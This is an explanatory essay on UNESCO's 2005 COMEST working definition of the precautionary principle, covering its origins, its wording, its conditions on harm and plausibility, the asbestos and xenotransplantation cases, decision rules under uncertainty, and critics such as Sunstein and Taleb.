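# UNESCO's 2005 definition of the precautionary principle and its use in arguments about advanced AI

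## Where the definition came from and what it says

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for deciding what to do about a serious harm that scientists can neither confirm nor rule out. The rules share the idea that a lack of scientific certainty about such a harm does not justify failing to act against it. The principle took shape in German and Swedish environmental law around 1970, and governments have since written it into agreements on the sea, the climate, biotechnology and food safety without ever settling on one wording. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) noted that the European Commission, UNESCO and the European Environment Agency had each proposed their own definition.

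Six experts wrote UNESCO's 2005 version for the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST). They offered it as a "working definition", and it covers harm from any human activity, to people as well as to nature. Because it is so broad, people can apply it to advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors), although the experts wrote about asbestos, climate change and genetically modified organisms.

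### COMEST and its expert group

COMEST is an advisory body that UNESCO's Executive Board created in May 1998. Under UNESCO's *Statutes of the COMEST* (1998), the Director-General appoints its 18 members, who serve four-year terms in a personal capacity. Their tasks include detecting early signs of risk and advising decision-makers, and they may call in outside specialists. After each session, the commission sends its recommendations to the Director-General, who passes them on to UNESCO's governing bodies. Sydnes (2021), in *COMEST*, quotes its mandate as formulating ethical principles that give decision-makers criteria beyond purely economic ones.

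By the time the commission took up precaution, more than 60 international agreements contained some form of the principle, and countries interpreted it differently. Ministries within the same country also differed, and biodiversity officials often meant something different by the principle than trade officials did. UNESCO's *Informe del Grupo de Expertos sobre el principio precautorio* (2005), the Spanish edition of the expert group's report, gives these differences and the principle's possible effects on science and technology as reasons for seeking a common approach. UNESCO convened the group under its 2002–2003 programme, which its member states had approved.

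Matthias Kaiser, director of Norway's national committee for research ethics in science and technology, chaired the group. The rapporteur was Jeroen van der Sluijs, who taught science, technology and society at Utrecht University. The other members were Sharon Beder, from the same field, at Wollongong in Australia; the philosopher Vittorio Hösle, at Notre Dame in the United States; Ann Kinzig, of the School of Life Sciences at Arizona State University; and Aída Kemelmajer de Carlucci, a judge on the supreme court of the Argentine province of Mendoza. None of the six held a post in industry or at a regulatory agency. COMEST adopted the final report in Bangkok in March 2005, according to *The Precautionary Principle*, a notice on a website about scientific uncertainty (Jeroen, 2005).

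The report advises member states but does not bind them. Its legal chapter describes even international organisations' declarations of principle as, strictly speaking, recommendations, though they can influence how states later write and interpret law. The working definition has even less legal standing, because a commission of individuals adopted it. Precaution does have legal force in some places, including the European Union. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* records that the EU's treaties name the principle without defining it, and that the EU's Court of Justice has recognised it as a general principle of law. Its force there comes from EU law, not from COMEST's wording.

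### The wording

The core of the definition is a single sentence about things people do that might cause "morally unacceptable harm". If such harm is "scientifically plausible but uncertain", the definition requires that "actions shall be taken to avoid or diminish that harm". The English text appears in *Ethical implications of scientific uncertainty in the context of climate change*, a set of slides by Hattingh, a Stellenbosch philosopher who was also a member of COMEST.

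Dolan and Rowley (2009), in *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station*, adopt an analysis that divides a precautionary principle into three parts: a condition about harm, a condition about knowledge, and a remedy. The explanatory clauses of the working definition specify each part.

Harm, to begin with, means harm to humans or to the environment. It counts as morally unacceptable if any one of these is true:

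- it threatens people's lives or health;
- it is serious and, for practical purposes, nobody can undo it;
- it is unfair to people now living or to later generations;
- whoever imposes it has not properly considered the human rights of those affected.

Under the knowledge condition, a harm must be plausible but still uncertain. The judgement that it is plausible must rest on scientific analysis, which excludes mere fantasy. The uncertainty may concern whether the activity causes the harm, how far the harm could extend, or something else. The experts also wanted the analysis to continue after a decision, so that people can revisit the measures they chose.

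At this point, the Spanish edition says the uncertainty is about the "capacidad" (capacity) of the possible harm, where the English has "causality". The English must be right, because one page earlier the Spanish text itself lists causality among the things that may be uncertain, along with the size, probability and nature of the harm.

In the definition, "actions" are interventions that people make before harm occurs to avoid or reduce it. They should be in proportion to the seriousness of the potential harm, and whoever chooses them should consider their good and bad effects and the moral implications of both acting and doing nothing. The choice should also result from a participatory process. The experts reasoned that a specialist may be an authority on the facts of a case but not on how to weigh the values at stake.

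The definition can be used to justify not acting. Dolan and Rowley, who worked for two mobile-phone industry associations, argued that radio signals from phones and masts fall outside the working definition because nobody had shown a scientifically plausible hazard at permitted levels. Their employers had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Dolan and Rowley used the definition as its drafters intended, since it calls for action only when the harm is scientifically plausible.

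### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The European Environment Agency lists prevention, risk, uncertainty and ignorance among the terms that people define confusingly when discussing precaution. UNESCO's experts took their definitions from decision theory.

Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. An insurer with decades of fire records can calculate the chance that a given kind of house will burn down. Under *uncertainty*, they know the possible outcomes but have no objective basis for the probabilities. A hiker who drinks from an untested stream may or may not fall ill, and there are no records to calculate the odds from. Under *ignorance*, people do not know what harms to expect, or have no idea how large they could be. When asbestos mining began in 1879, scientists did not yet know that the dust was dangerous.

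The difference matters because the usual method of rational choice needs probabilities. The classic formula, which the experts quote, is

risk = probability × harm.

If a fire would cost a building's owner 200,000 euros and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening this year, the expected loss is 200 euros, which the owner can compare with the price of a sprinkler. If the probability is unknown, the owner can't calculate the expected loss. The experts saw precaution as a rational way to decide in such cases.

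The definition covers ignorance less well. Nobody can judge whether a harm is plausible until someone has thought of it, so an unforeseen harm cannot trigger a duty to act. A suspected harm can trigger that duty even if nobody knows how large it would be. For unforeseen harms, the experts recommended more general protection through continuous monitoring, systems that can absorb shocks, and several competing technologies instead of one that everybody depends on.

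*Prevention* is action against a harm whose probability people can reliably estimate. A water company that knows how illness rises with the level of a contaminant can agree on an acceptable risk and treat the water until it meets that level. *Precaution* is action without such an estimate, as when a regulator restricts a new pesticide because laboratory tests suggest that it damages the nervous system, though nobody can yet quantify the danger to people. The boundary is not sharp because science always involves some doubt, as the European Commission acknowledges in a text quoted by the OECD. The OECD also cites the economists Gollier and Treich, who see precaution as managing the wait for better information. A harm can therefore call for precaution at first and for prevention once there is enough evidence to estimate its probability.

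Asbestos is the main historical case in the experts' report. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned that asbestos dust was harmful. In 1906 a report from a French factory described the deaths of 50 women who had worked with asbestos textiles, and recommended controls. Animal experiments gave good grounds for suspicion in 1911, but Britain's factory department decided that year and again in 1917 that the evidence was insufficient to justify further measures. The Merewether report of 1930 then found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of long-term workers at a factory in Rochdale. The next year Britain introduced dust rules that covered only manufacturing, and it hardly enforced them. Between 1959 and 1964 researchers identified mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year of appearing, in workers, people who lived near the sites and the wider public.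 France and the European Union banned all forms of asbestos in 1998–1999, a century after Deane's warning.

A Dutch study estimated the harm caused by part of the delay. In 1965 the link between asbestos and mesothelioma was plausible but unproven. If the Netherlands had banned asbestos then, instead of in 1993, when the danger was common knowledge, it would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved 19 billion euros in building costs and compensation. The Dutch health ministry projected 52,600 victims and 30 billion euros in costs for 1969 to 2030, so the earlier ban would have avoided nearly two-thirds of both. The experts would class the 1993 ban as prevention, since the danger was known by then, whereas a ban in 1965 would have been precaution.

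This case is good evidence of the harm that waiting can do when a warning is correct. It doesn't show how often warnings are correct, because the experts chose it knowing how it ended. They acknowledged that precautionary measures can also prove unnecessary, and thought decision-makers would have to balance the two risks case by case. A ban was also not the only option. The experts thought the warnings of 1898–1906 could have led immediately to lower exposure and to long-term studies of workers' health, both of which were feasible at the time.

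### How it differs from earlier formulations

Four earlier texts come up most often in comparisons. Ministers from eight countries and a member of the European Commission agreed the London Declaration at the *Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1987). The Rio Declaration came out of the 1992 UN Conference on Environment and Development. The OECD describes the Wingspread Statement of 1998 as an academic definition. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out how the EU would use the principle in its policies.

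| Text | What triggers it | Does it permit or require action? |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1987 | Possible damage to the North Sea from the most dangerous substances, before clear proof of cause | Permits it in the general statement; firmer in the commitments |
| Rio, 1992 | Threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Rules out one excuse for delay |
| Wingspread, 1998 | An activity that threatens harm to health or the environment | Requires it |
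| European Commission, 2000 | Inconclusive evidence, plus reasonable grounds for concern that effects may breach the EU's chosen level of protection | Requires a considered decision, which may be to do nothing |
| COMEST, 2005 | Morally unacceptable harm that is plausible but uncertain | Requires it |

Two of these entries depart from the experts' own reading. They classed London as conditional because its preamble describes an approach that "may require action". Further down, the ministers commit themselves to cutting emissions of persistent, toxic substances at source, "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link", and aim to halve the total between 1985 and 1995. These commitments were political and lacked the force of a treaty, but they go well beyond permitting action. The experts made the opposite mistake with the Commission's communication, which they read as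 requiring intervention. The OECD's summary shows that, under the communication, the right response may sometimes be to do nothing, or at least to adopt no binding measure.

Rio's formula is harder to follow because it has several negatives. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, *lack* of full certainty shall *not* be a reason for *postponing* cost-effective measures. A government breaks this rule if it cites scientific doubt as its reason for waiting, but not if it cites the expense. The experts called the formula rather weak because it only obliges governments to consider a precautionary step.

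The Wingspread statement, which the experts left out of their comparison table, is the version closest in strength to the working definition. Both require action under uncertainty, rather than only rejecting uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. But Wingspread applies this duty to threats of harm in general, while COMEST's experts limited it to harm that is morally unacceptable and scientifically plausible, and added a requirement of proportionality. The New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle* fairly describes the result as a compromise formulation that answers critics of earlier versions.

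"Morally unacceptable" is the more unusual of the definition's two distinctive phrases. The experts argued that words such as "serious" and "irreversible" already express a judgement about which harms people should have to accept, and they chose to make that judgement explicit. Under the definition, a harm of any size can qualify if it falls unfairly on some people or is imposed without regard for human rights. A reversible harm that a company imposes on a poor community can therefore meet the definition while falling outside Rio's wording. The phrase also gives officials no fixed standard to apply. Under the Commission's text, they can ask what level of protection the EU has chosen, but no authority has decided what is morally unacceptable. The experts hoped that people who disagree about ethical theory would still often agree about particular cases.

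"Shall be taken" makes a response mandatory but leaves its form open, from simple restrictions on a practice to a complete ban. Elsewhere in the report, the experts narrow the cases, for instance to those where waiting would make effective action much harder or more costly. The difference between "shall" and "may" would have mattered for Britain's factory department in 1917, when the French deaths and the animal experiments were already on record. Under a rule that action "may" be necessary, the department could have ordered new dust controls or taken no further action, as it did. The working definition would have required some measure, but the department could still have chosen between ventilation, medical follow-up of the workers and something stricter.

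## What kind of possible harm calls for precaution

Britain's factory department had a sound warning in 1917, but governments also receive many warnings that are wrong, and they cannot act on every one. The working definition's conditions on harm and plausibility give officials a way to choose which warnings to act on.

### Harm that people should not have to accept

Danger to human life or health is the clearest of the four tests for morally unacceptable harm, and UNESCO's experts set no minimum number of victims. Serious and effectively irreversible harm can qualify even if it endangers no one. Some people value forests and species for what they do for humans, while others think they have value of their own. The experts saw no need to choose between these views, because people who hold either one can regard the loss of a species as morally unacceptable.

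In applying the fairness test to later generations, the experts were worried about discounting, a standard step in cost-benefit analysis. Analysts who discount future losses treat a euro lost in 50 years as less than a euro lost today, on the assumption that people will be richer by then. At a rate of 4 per cent a year, damage of 1 million euros counts as about 141,000 euros if it happens in 50 years and about 20,000 in 100. A project with modest profits now and heavy damage later can easily pass such an analysis, although the people who suffer the damage may value it quite differently. The experts concluded that a significant long-term harm is reason enough to act now, even if it threatens nobody alive today.

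For people alive today, UNESCO's 2005 report does not call for an equal division of benefits and risks. It objects to people creating a risk and leaving their neighbours, or another country, to bear the harm. Cost-benefit analysis can also hide this unfairness. If a factory earns its owners 10 million euros and costs the villages around it 6 million, the analyst records a net gain of 4 million, which doesn't show that the villagers lost money.

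The remaining test, about human rights, is closely tied to consent. The experts held that decision-makers need the consent of the people their decision affects, and that those people need free access to the relevant information. If decision-makers cannot get everyone's consent, or if people disagree, they should at least consult those affected and let their views shape the outcome. The principle therefore does not cover harms that can reach only people who take up an activity voluntarily and know the risks, because the experts did not count such harms as morally unacceptable.

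The experts also used decision theory to argue for treating risks to others differently from risks to oneself. When nobody knows the probabilities, a person can choose by several rational rules, and the best one depends on how that person feels about risk. A cautious rule called *maximin* picks the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Someone risking only their own savings might reasonably reject it, because following it means passing up opportunities. But the experts thought it seemed the only rational rule when other people would suffer the losses. It may be unfair to gamble with other people's welfare, but this claim goes too far, because those people can also lose from a benefit that never arrives, and maximin gives that loss little weight unless it is the worst possible outcome.

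Von Schomberg (2006), in *The precautionary principle and its normative challenges*, argued that words such as "serious" cannot serve as a trigger for precaution in public policy, because using them only starts a new argument about how serious is serious enough. He gave the example of a Dutch advisory committee that assessed a herbicide-resistant oilseed rape in 1994 and concluded that the spread of its genes to wild relatives would have no "persistently unacceptable impact". The committee took nature as its standard and considered an effect acceptable if nature could counterbalance it. People had until recently believed that such gene flow was unnatural, but researchers then found that it occurs in nature under some conditions, so the same effect became acceptable even though the crop had not changed.

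The objection applies to "morally unacceptable" at least as much as to "serious". Von Schomberg's own solution was to ask only whether an effect would breach the level of protection a government has chosen. But the EU's treaty says only that this level should be "high", and he accepted that what counts as high changes over time, so officials who follow his advice will have much the same argument about the word "high". Officials who use the four tests will still argue, but they will know what the argument should be about.

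### Blame for not finding out

People who cause harm without knowing it usually have an excuse, unless they made no effort to find out. Philosophers and lawyers call this *culpable ignorance*, and the experts treated it as one of the main ethical foundations of precaution. Their example was the owner of an old car. Anyone who drives one knows that old cars tend to develop faults, so the owner has a duty to have the brakes checked, and is responsible if they fail because nobody checked them. Because the owner's fault is the failure to check, an owner who skips the check is just as negligent if no accident happens.

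The precautionary principle can also guide a decision before anything has gone wrong. If people know very little about what an activity might do, they may have reason to postpone it while they do research. If they think they cannot learn enough, they may have reason not to start, even when they expect large benefits.

That last step depends on a moral difference between acting and failing to act. In decision theory, doing nothing is just another option. In traditional ethics, people usually bear more responsibility for what they do than for what they fail to do, and many doctors see an important difference between killing a patient and letting one die. This difference supports caution by a company that wants to launch a product, but it gives less support to a government duty to intervene, because a regulator that permits the product has only failed to act. On this view, the factory department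 of 1917 would bear less blame than the factory owners.

The experts' idea of special responsibility helps to close that gap. Some roles carry stronger duties. Guardians have such duties towards children, for example, and scientists have a duty to tell the public about uncertainty. By the same reasoning, an inspectorate whose job is to protect workers has little excuse for failing to investigate a warning about dust.

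### Plausible, though perhaps not probable

To be plausible, a suspicion of harm must fit with background scientific knowledge. The person who raises it should be able to describe a causal mechanism, a process by which the activity would produce the harm. If nobody knows the mechanism, there must be evidence of a possible statistical correlation. A hypothesis is implausible if it requires rejecting widely accepted theories and facts or relies on radically new and unknown mechanisms. Obscure and complicated hypotheses are also less plausible than simple, direct ones.

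These rules exclude many fanciful ideas, but they might also exclude a correct idea that is ahead of its time. The experts cited John Snow, the London doctor who in 1854 recommended removing the handles of water pumps to stop a cholera epidemic, although evidence linking the pumps to the disease was still weak. Snow had a correlation, so the lack of a proven mechanism need not have counted against him. But his explanation contradicted most medical authorities, who believed that foul air spread cholera, so an official who applied the rules strictly could have dismissed it. The rules work better if "widely accepted" means well tested, not merely popular among the experts of the day.

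Plausibility differs from probability. The experts illustrated this with an example that Resnik published in 2003. A man finds a lump on his skin, which could be cancerous or benign. He can treat cancer as a serious possibility and see a doctor even if he thinks it quite unlikely or has no idea how likely it is. Without enough evidence, he should suspend judgement about which hypothesis is true. But staying at home is also a decision, so he must still choose whether to see a doctor.

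The example is persuasive partly because an examination is cheap and harmless. The same evidence would not persuade anyone to have a limb removed. So plausibility can justify taking a danger seriously, but how much to do about it is a matter of proportionality.

Von Schomberg similarly read the European Commission's phrase "reasonable grounds for concern" as a judgement about the quality of the available information, not the likelihood of harm. His example was the dispute over genetically modified crops. Biotechnologists predicted the crops' effects by analogy with conventional plant breeding, which has a long record. Ecologists compared the crops to species introduced into a new environment, some of which become pests. He considered both analogies plausible and expected the disagreement to take decades to resolve. Until then, nobody could attach a reliable probability to the long-term effects.

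### The five conditions

Later in their report, the experts set out five conditions under which the principle applies:

- There is considerable scientific uncertainty.
- There are scientifically reasonable scenarios or models of the possible harm.
- Researchers cannot reduce the uncertainty in the short term without increasing ignorance about other relevant factors.
- The harm is serious enough, or irreversible for present or future generations, or otherwise morally unacceptable.
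- People need to act now, because effective action would be much harder or more costly later.

The condition about research reflects the experts' point that a study can look more certain because it leaves out things that matter. For example, a toxicologist can get a firm answer about one chemical in one breed of rat by keeping everything else constant, but that answer may reveal little about the effects on people who encounter the chemical mixed with hundreds of others.

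The experts' practical guidance describes cases that do not call for precaution. If further research could soon settle the question, officials should do the research. If a harm is reversible and will be no harder to deal with later, officials can wait for the first signs of it. If the only doubt is whether an unlikely harm will happen, the question is how much protection a society wants. The experts made an exception for outcomes so grave that they are morally unacceptable even at a very remote probability, and their example was human extinction.

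The five conditions are stricter than the definition, though Hattingh presents both in the same set of slides without noting the difference. Suppose a company plans to release a chemical that may give people in a poor district rashes, which would clear up once the release stopped. The possible harm threatens health and falls unfairly on one group, so it meets the definition. But the authorities could stop the release just as cheaply after the first rashes appeared, so there may be no need to act now. Read strictly, the conditions would let the company expose the residents and wait to see whether they got rashes, which is hard to reconcile with what the experts wrote about consent. It makes more sense to let urgency guide when officials act, without treating a lack of urgency as permission to impose the harm in the meantime.

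### Viruses in transplanted pig organs

The experts' fullest example of the conditions is xenotransplantation, or transplanting animal organs into people. Pigs carry porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs) in their inherited DNA, so keeping the animals clean does not remove the viruses. The worry is that a PERV could infect a patient who receives a pig's heart, and then spread. PERVs would endanger human health in this way only if seven things were all true.

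| Link in the chain | Evidence in 2005 |
|---|---|
| 1. The virus is present in the donor pig's cells | Laboratory studies |
| 2. It can infect human cells | Laboratory studies |
| 3. The transplanted cells or organ release it | Mice with deficient immune systems |
| 4. The released virus can infect the recipient's tissues | Mice with deficient immune systems |
| 5. It can reproduce in the recipient | Unproven |
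| 6. The recipient sheds it and passes it to other people | Unproven |
| 7. The infection causes disease in humans | Unproven |

This danger requires every link to hold, and nobody had shown a PERV passing directly from pig cells to human cells outside a laboratory. A sceptic could fairly say that a chain of seven links is unlikely to hold. If each of the three unproven links had an even chance of holding, the chance that all three held would be one in eight. If each had a chance of one in 100, it would be one in a million. Nobody could calculate the risk, because there was no evidence for choosing between figures like these.

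They found the scenario plausible because scientists had already demonstrated four of its links and could not rule out the others. There was also a precedent in a widely known theory of the origin of HIV, in which monkey viruses became able to reproduce in humans after people had contact with the animals, and then spread from person to person. Besides PERVs, pigs might carry other dangerous viruses that nobody had identified.

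The other conditions also seemed to hold. An epidemic would threaten human health and could be irreversible, and it might be too late to do much once the virus had begun to spread. Research could not easily settle the matter in advance, because finding out what happens in patients would require transplanting pig organs into them, which would create that same risk. The experts concluded that precautionary measures might be warranted but did not say which ones.

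The sixth link is so important because of consent. A patient dying of heart failure may knowingly accept the danger of infection, and if only the patient could be harmed, the experts' exception for voluntary risks would apply. But once the virus can pass to a nurse or a child at home, it threatens people who have not accepted that risk.

Surgeons have since transplanted pig organs into patients, and no clinical trial has found a PERV infection. The scenario now looks less threatening than it did in 2005, but this does not show that the experts misjudged it, because they were asking what to do before that evidence existed.

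### Objections to the trigger

Critics often complain that almost any fear can pass as plausible. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, cite Whelan's charge that the principle distracts people with "purely hypothetical threats". UNESCO's experts made their definition vulnerable to this complaint by explaining "scientifically defensible" as "not easily refuted". Nobody can refute the suggestion that bread has an undiscovered slow effect on health. But one could say the same about rice, or suggest that bread prevents a disease, so the idea gives nobody a reason to stop eating bread.

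Requiring a mechanism or a correlation rules out most such cases. One example is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. The paper behind it was fraudulent, and well-conducted studies have found no connection. The experts could have made their rule clearer by adding that the evidence must support the particular danger more than it supports the opposite suspicion. Some cases would still be hard because the evidence is real but thin. Von Schomberg excluded dangers for which there is no scientific indication, and admitted that drawing the line involves a value judgement.

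Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would narrow the trigger by looking at the harm instead of the evidence. They would invoke the principle only against ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and that nobody can reverse, such as the extinction of humanity. Their argument begins with repeated risks. If an activity has a probability *p* of causing ruin each time, and people do it *n* times, the chance of ruin at some point is

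1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an action carries a one in 10,000 risk of ruin each time, the chance of ruin is about 63 per cent after 10,000 repetitions and more than 99 per cent after 50,000. A gambler who loses everything cannot keep playing to win it back, as one who loses only part of a fortune can. Taleb and colleagues add that the harm of ruin is effectively infinite because it lasts for ever, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

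The argument about repetition is sound as long as the risk stays the same and people keep taking it. The argument from infinity doesn't settle whether to use a technology. If any chance of ruin outweighs everything else, so does a small chance that *refusing* the technology leads to ruin. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero and taking only "genuine" ones seriously. But deciding which risks are genuine requires a judgement of plausibility much like the one UNESCO's experts described. Taleb and colleagues apply the principle to genetically modified crops but not to small amounts of nuclear energy, and many biologists would reject the first judgement.

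Asbestos is the best argument against restricting the principle to risks of ruin, as Taleb and colleagues do. It killed a great many people without threatening humanity, so under their rule it would have been a matter for ordinary risk management, which had already failed for decades. The two positions are closer than they look, however, because Taleb and colleagues agree that there was a precautionary case against cigarettes before the evidence was conclusive. They reserve the *principle* for ruin because they want it to override every other consideration. UNESCO's experts could apply it to a wider range of harms because their definition calls for a proportionate response, which may be modest.

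Another criticism is that imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it is wrong, regardless of the size of the harm. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar take this view of "morally unacceptable" from Petrenko and McArthur, who compared such risks to Russian roulette. A person may choose to play it alone, but it is wrong to point the gun at someone who has not consented, even if the chance of a shot is one in many millions and whatever anyone stands to gain. This view explains why precaution can be a duty even though people are often free to prefer a bold choice to a safe one in their own lives.

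UNESCO's report already includes much of this in its human rights test and its exception for voluntary risks. But it does not make consent the only test, with good reason. Future generations cannot agree to anything, so a strict rule of consent would forbid every decision that puts them at some risk. Such a rule also cannot explain why it is wrong to destroy a species when no person is in danger.

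Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar raise a related difficulty using road traffic, which kills people who never agreed to the danger but which societies allow because they want fast, cheap transport. A strict moral duty would not permit that trade-off, so they conclude that precaution is a *political* principle, which a community balances against its other aims. Traffic is an awkward example because the number of deaths is fairly predictable, so UNESCO's experts would treat it as a case for prevention rather than precaution, but the point still holds for uncertain harms. The experts also expected some balancing, but in choosing a response, not in deciding whether a harm is unacceptable.

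## What precaution requires once it is called for

The balancing begins with choosing a measure. UNESCO's experts distinguished measures that make the harm less likely from measures that contain it, by limiting its extent and making it easier to control. A hospital that transplants pig organs could do both by using only pigs screened for viruses and by testing patients and their families for years afterwards, so that doctors catch an infection before it spreads far. Besides restrictions and bans, the experts' measures include making the threatened system more resilient and developing technology to control the damage.

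### Proportion, participation and review

A proportionate measure fits the size of the possible harm and the level of protection a society has chosen. The experts did not aim for zero risk, which is seldom achievable, and they treated cost as only one part of the judgement. They also wanted governments to treat similar cases alike, so a government that restricts one solvent needs a reason to leave an equally suspect one alone. They considered a risk-management strategy robust if it would still be reasonable when the danger turned out smaller or larger than expected. Dust extraction in asbestos factories would have met that standard in 1906. It would have wasted a modest amount of money if asbestos had proved harmless, and it would have saved many lives because asbestos was deadly.

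Whoever chooses the measure must also weigh the moral implications of acting and of doing nothing. When deciding whether to restrict a pesticide, for example, they have to consider what farmers would spray instead and who would breathe in the pesticide while they wait.

The experts wanted a participatory choice for practical reasons as well as moral ones about values and consent. People who live or work near a hazard may know which data are sound and which measures would work locally. Precaution also has to outlast governments, and new governments tend to undo what their predecessors did. The experts therefore preferred broad agreement across parties to a narrow parliamentary majority, though they admitted that seeking it takes time and may win few votes. The time it takes is a problem for a principle meant for cases in which delay is harmful, because a company that profits from delay can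 prolong the talks. Officials can reduce the problem by imposing a provisional measure while the discussion continues.

Officials should keep reviewing whatever measure they choose, because monitoring may produce enough evidence to manage the danger as an ordinary risk. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* also recommends long-term monitoring and research into early warnings. A small, closely watched release can reveal more than a total ban, which is a reason to prefer the release if it is not itself too dangerous.

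### Choosing without probabilities

UNESCO's experts did not object to maximizing expected value under risk, but the calculation needs probabilities, which are missing under uncertainty. Cost-benefit analysis, which has been central to American rule-making since 1981, has the same problem. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes cases without reliable probabilities as the method's major blind spot.

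The experts also objected that cost-benefit analysts who put a price on clean air assume manufactured goods could replace it without any loss of welfare. They said these analysts also tend to overlook irreversibility. A country that preserves a valley can still flood it later, but flooding is hard to undo. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains economists' partial remedy, *option value*, in which the analyst gives extra credit to a choice that keeps other choices open. The experts still wanted to use cost-benefit analysis, but to read its results cautiously and add public debate.

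Much can depend on the decision rule. In a small example, a regulator can either release a new wood preservative for general use or restrict it to a few sites. The figures are invented and are in millions of euros.

| Option | If it is safe | If it is harmful | Expected value at a 5 per cent chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | +100 | −400 | +75 |
| Restricted use | +20 | −10 | +18.5 |

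The expected value of general release is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 75, so a regulator who trusts the 5 per cent figure should release the product. Under maximin, the regulator compares only the worst outcomes, regardless of their probabilities, and chooses restricted use because a loss of 10 is better than a loss of 400.

Release has the higher expected value as long as the chance of harm is below about 17 per cent. If toxicologists cannot say whether the chance is 1 per cent or 40, this calculation cannot determine whether to release the product. Maximin does give an answer, but it leads to restriction too readily, since it would do so even if a safe product were worth 10 billion euros.

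UNESCO's experts saw the basic idea of precaution in maximin and thought that rule reasonable when people have little to gain and much to lose. They left it out of the working definition, which asks decision-makers to consider a measure's good and bad effects. A regulator who follows the definition must therefore count the 80 million euros forgone by restricting the preservative if it is safe.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed that maximin is sensible when four conditions hold: nobody has reliable probabilities, the options maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes, those outcomes are realistic, and people care little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum. The working definition's trigger resembles the first three conditions but not the fourth. People usually disagree about the fourth, because hardly anyone defends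 a technology they expect to gain little from.

Another rule, *minimax regret*, gives more weight to lost benefits. For each option, the regulator works out the maximum regret, which is the most its result could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and then picks the option where this is lowest. In the table, the maximum regret is 390 for release and 80 for restriction, so this rule also favours restriction. But if a safe product were worth 500, the maximum regret for restriction would rise to 480, and the rule would favour release. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called maximin a terrible idea for regulation in general, though attractive in some circumstances, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. That view is compatible with the experts' remark about having little to gain, but not with their claim that maximin seems the only rational rule when others bear the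 losses.

### Bans and exceptions

A ban is the most obvious way to avoid a worst case, and UNESCO's experts accepted that it is sometimes the only possible response. However, the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Prudent precaution* (2008) states that precaution does not necessarily mean keeping a product off the market.

The experts harshly criticized how governments use bans. They said a ban is often a "panic" reaction, and is the cheapest way to satisfy critics at home or abroad because the government does not have to set up a system for managing the activity. Without long-term enforcement, the activity tends to continue out of control while the government hides behind the ban. For example, if a state outlaws a pesticide but hires no inspectors, farmers may buy it from smugglers without a label or instructions.

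The experts also discussed a new AIDS drug with unknown and possibly fatal side effects. A country where the epidemic will kill many people anyway may be justified in allowing the drug, even if this seems contrary to precaution. The experts presented this as a case in which local circumstances justify departing from the principle. But the country doesn't need to depart from it, because their own definition requires decision-makers to consider what will happen if they do nothing, and patients who understand the danger can consent to it. A country that allows the drug, tells patients what is still unknown and records the side effects is following the definition quite closely.

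### What developers and governments owe

The experts placed the main burden of showing safety on whoever proposes a new technology or activity, as the Wingspread statement had done. This rule appears in their legal chapter and practical guidance but not in the working definition, so someone can accept the definition without accepting the rule.

A rule that makers must show their products are safe is more reasonable if it requires evidence that meets a set standard. Critics often take it to require proof of absolute safety, which nobody could provide. The rule's main advantage is that it gives makers an incentive to research safety, because they need the evidence to sell their products. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to investigate. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri would divide the burden of proof, so that opponents must offer some evidence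 of serious harm and developers must supply information about their product.

UNESCO's experts allowed a different trade-off, in which developers prove less beforehand but face stricter liability afterwards. This can work for a harm that appears quickly and has an obvious cause. It would have worked badly for asbestos, because a country's mesothelioma cases peak 50 to 60 years after its asbestos imports do, and by then the company responsible may no longer exist.

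Neither arrangement works if the company keeps the evidence to itself, which the experts called *imposed ignorance*. Outsiders who know that a company is withholding a study can go to court for it. Otherwise, they often depend on an employee to reveal it, and that employee may be sued. The experts thought secrecy was no longer acceptable for products that might endanger the public, and they wanted protection for whistleblowers with justified concerns. They did not want to encourage general disloyalty, and hoped the threat of exposure would lead companies to create internal channels for complaints. But they proposed no specific legal protection, so this is one of the less developed parts of their advice.

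Governments should pay for independent experts who can contradict biased assessments. Companies and campaigners both have reasons to exaggerate or play down scientific doubt, either to delay a rule or to get a technology banned, and a government without its own experts will find it hard to tell which doubts are genuine. Officials also tend to consult the same people repeatedly or define the question too narrowly, so UNESCO's experts advised them to look for dissenting specialists and to include the social sciences and humanities.

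### When the restriction does the harm

The best-known objection to precaution is that restrictions can be dangerous too. Sunstein argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, strict testing of medicines protects patients from harmful drugs but also keeps them from getting some that would help. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

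Sunstein's most detailed example was arsenic in American drinking water. A stricter limit would cost more than 200 million dollars a year and might save as few as six lives a year or more than 100. But spending also makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of this effect ranged from one death for every 7 million dollars of regulatory cost to one for every 50 million, or between 4 and 29 deaths a year. Higher water bills might also drive some households to private wells that contain more arsenic. Sunstein did not endorse any of these estimates, and his argument required only that the rule might kill people.

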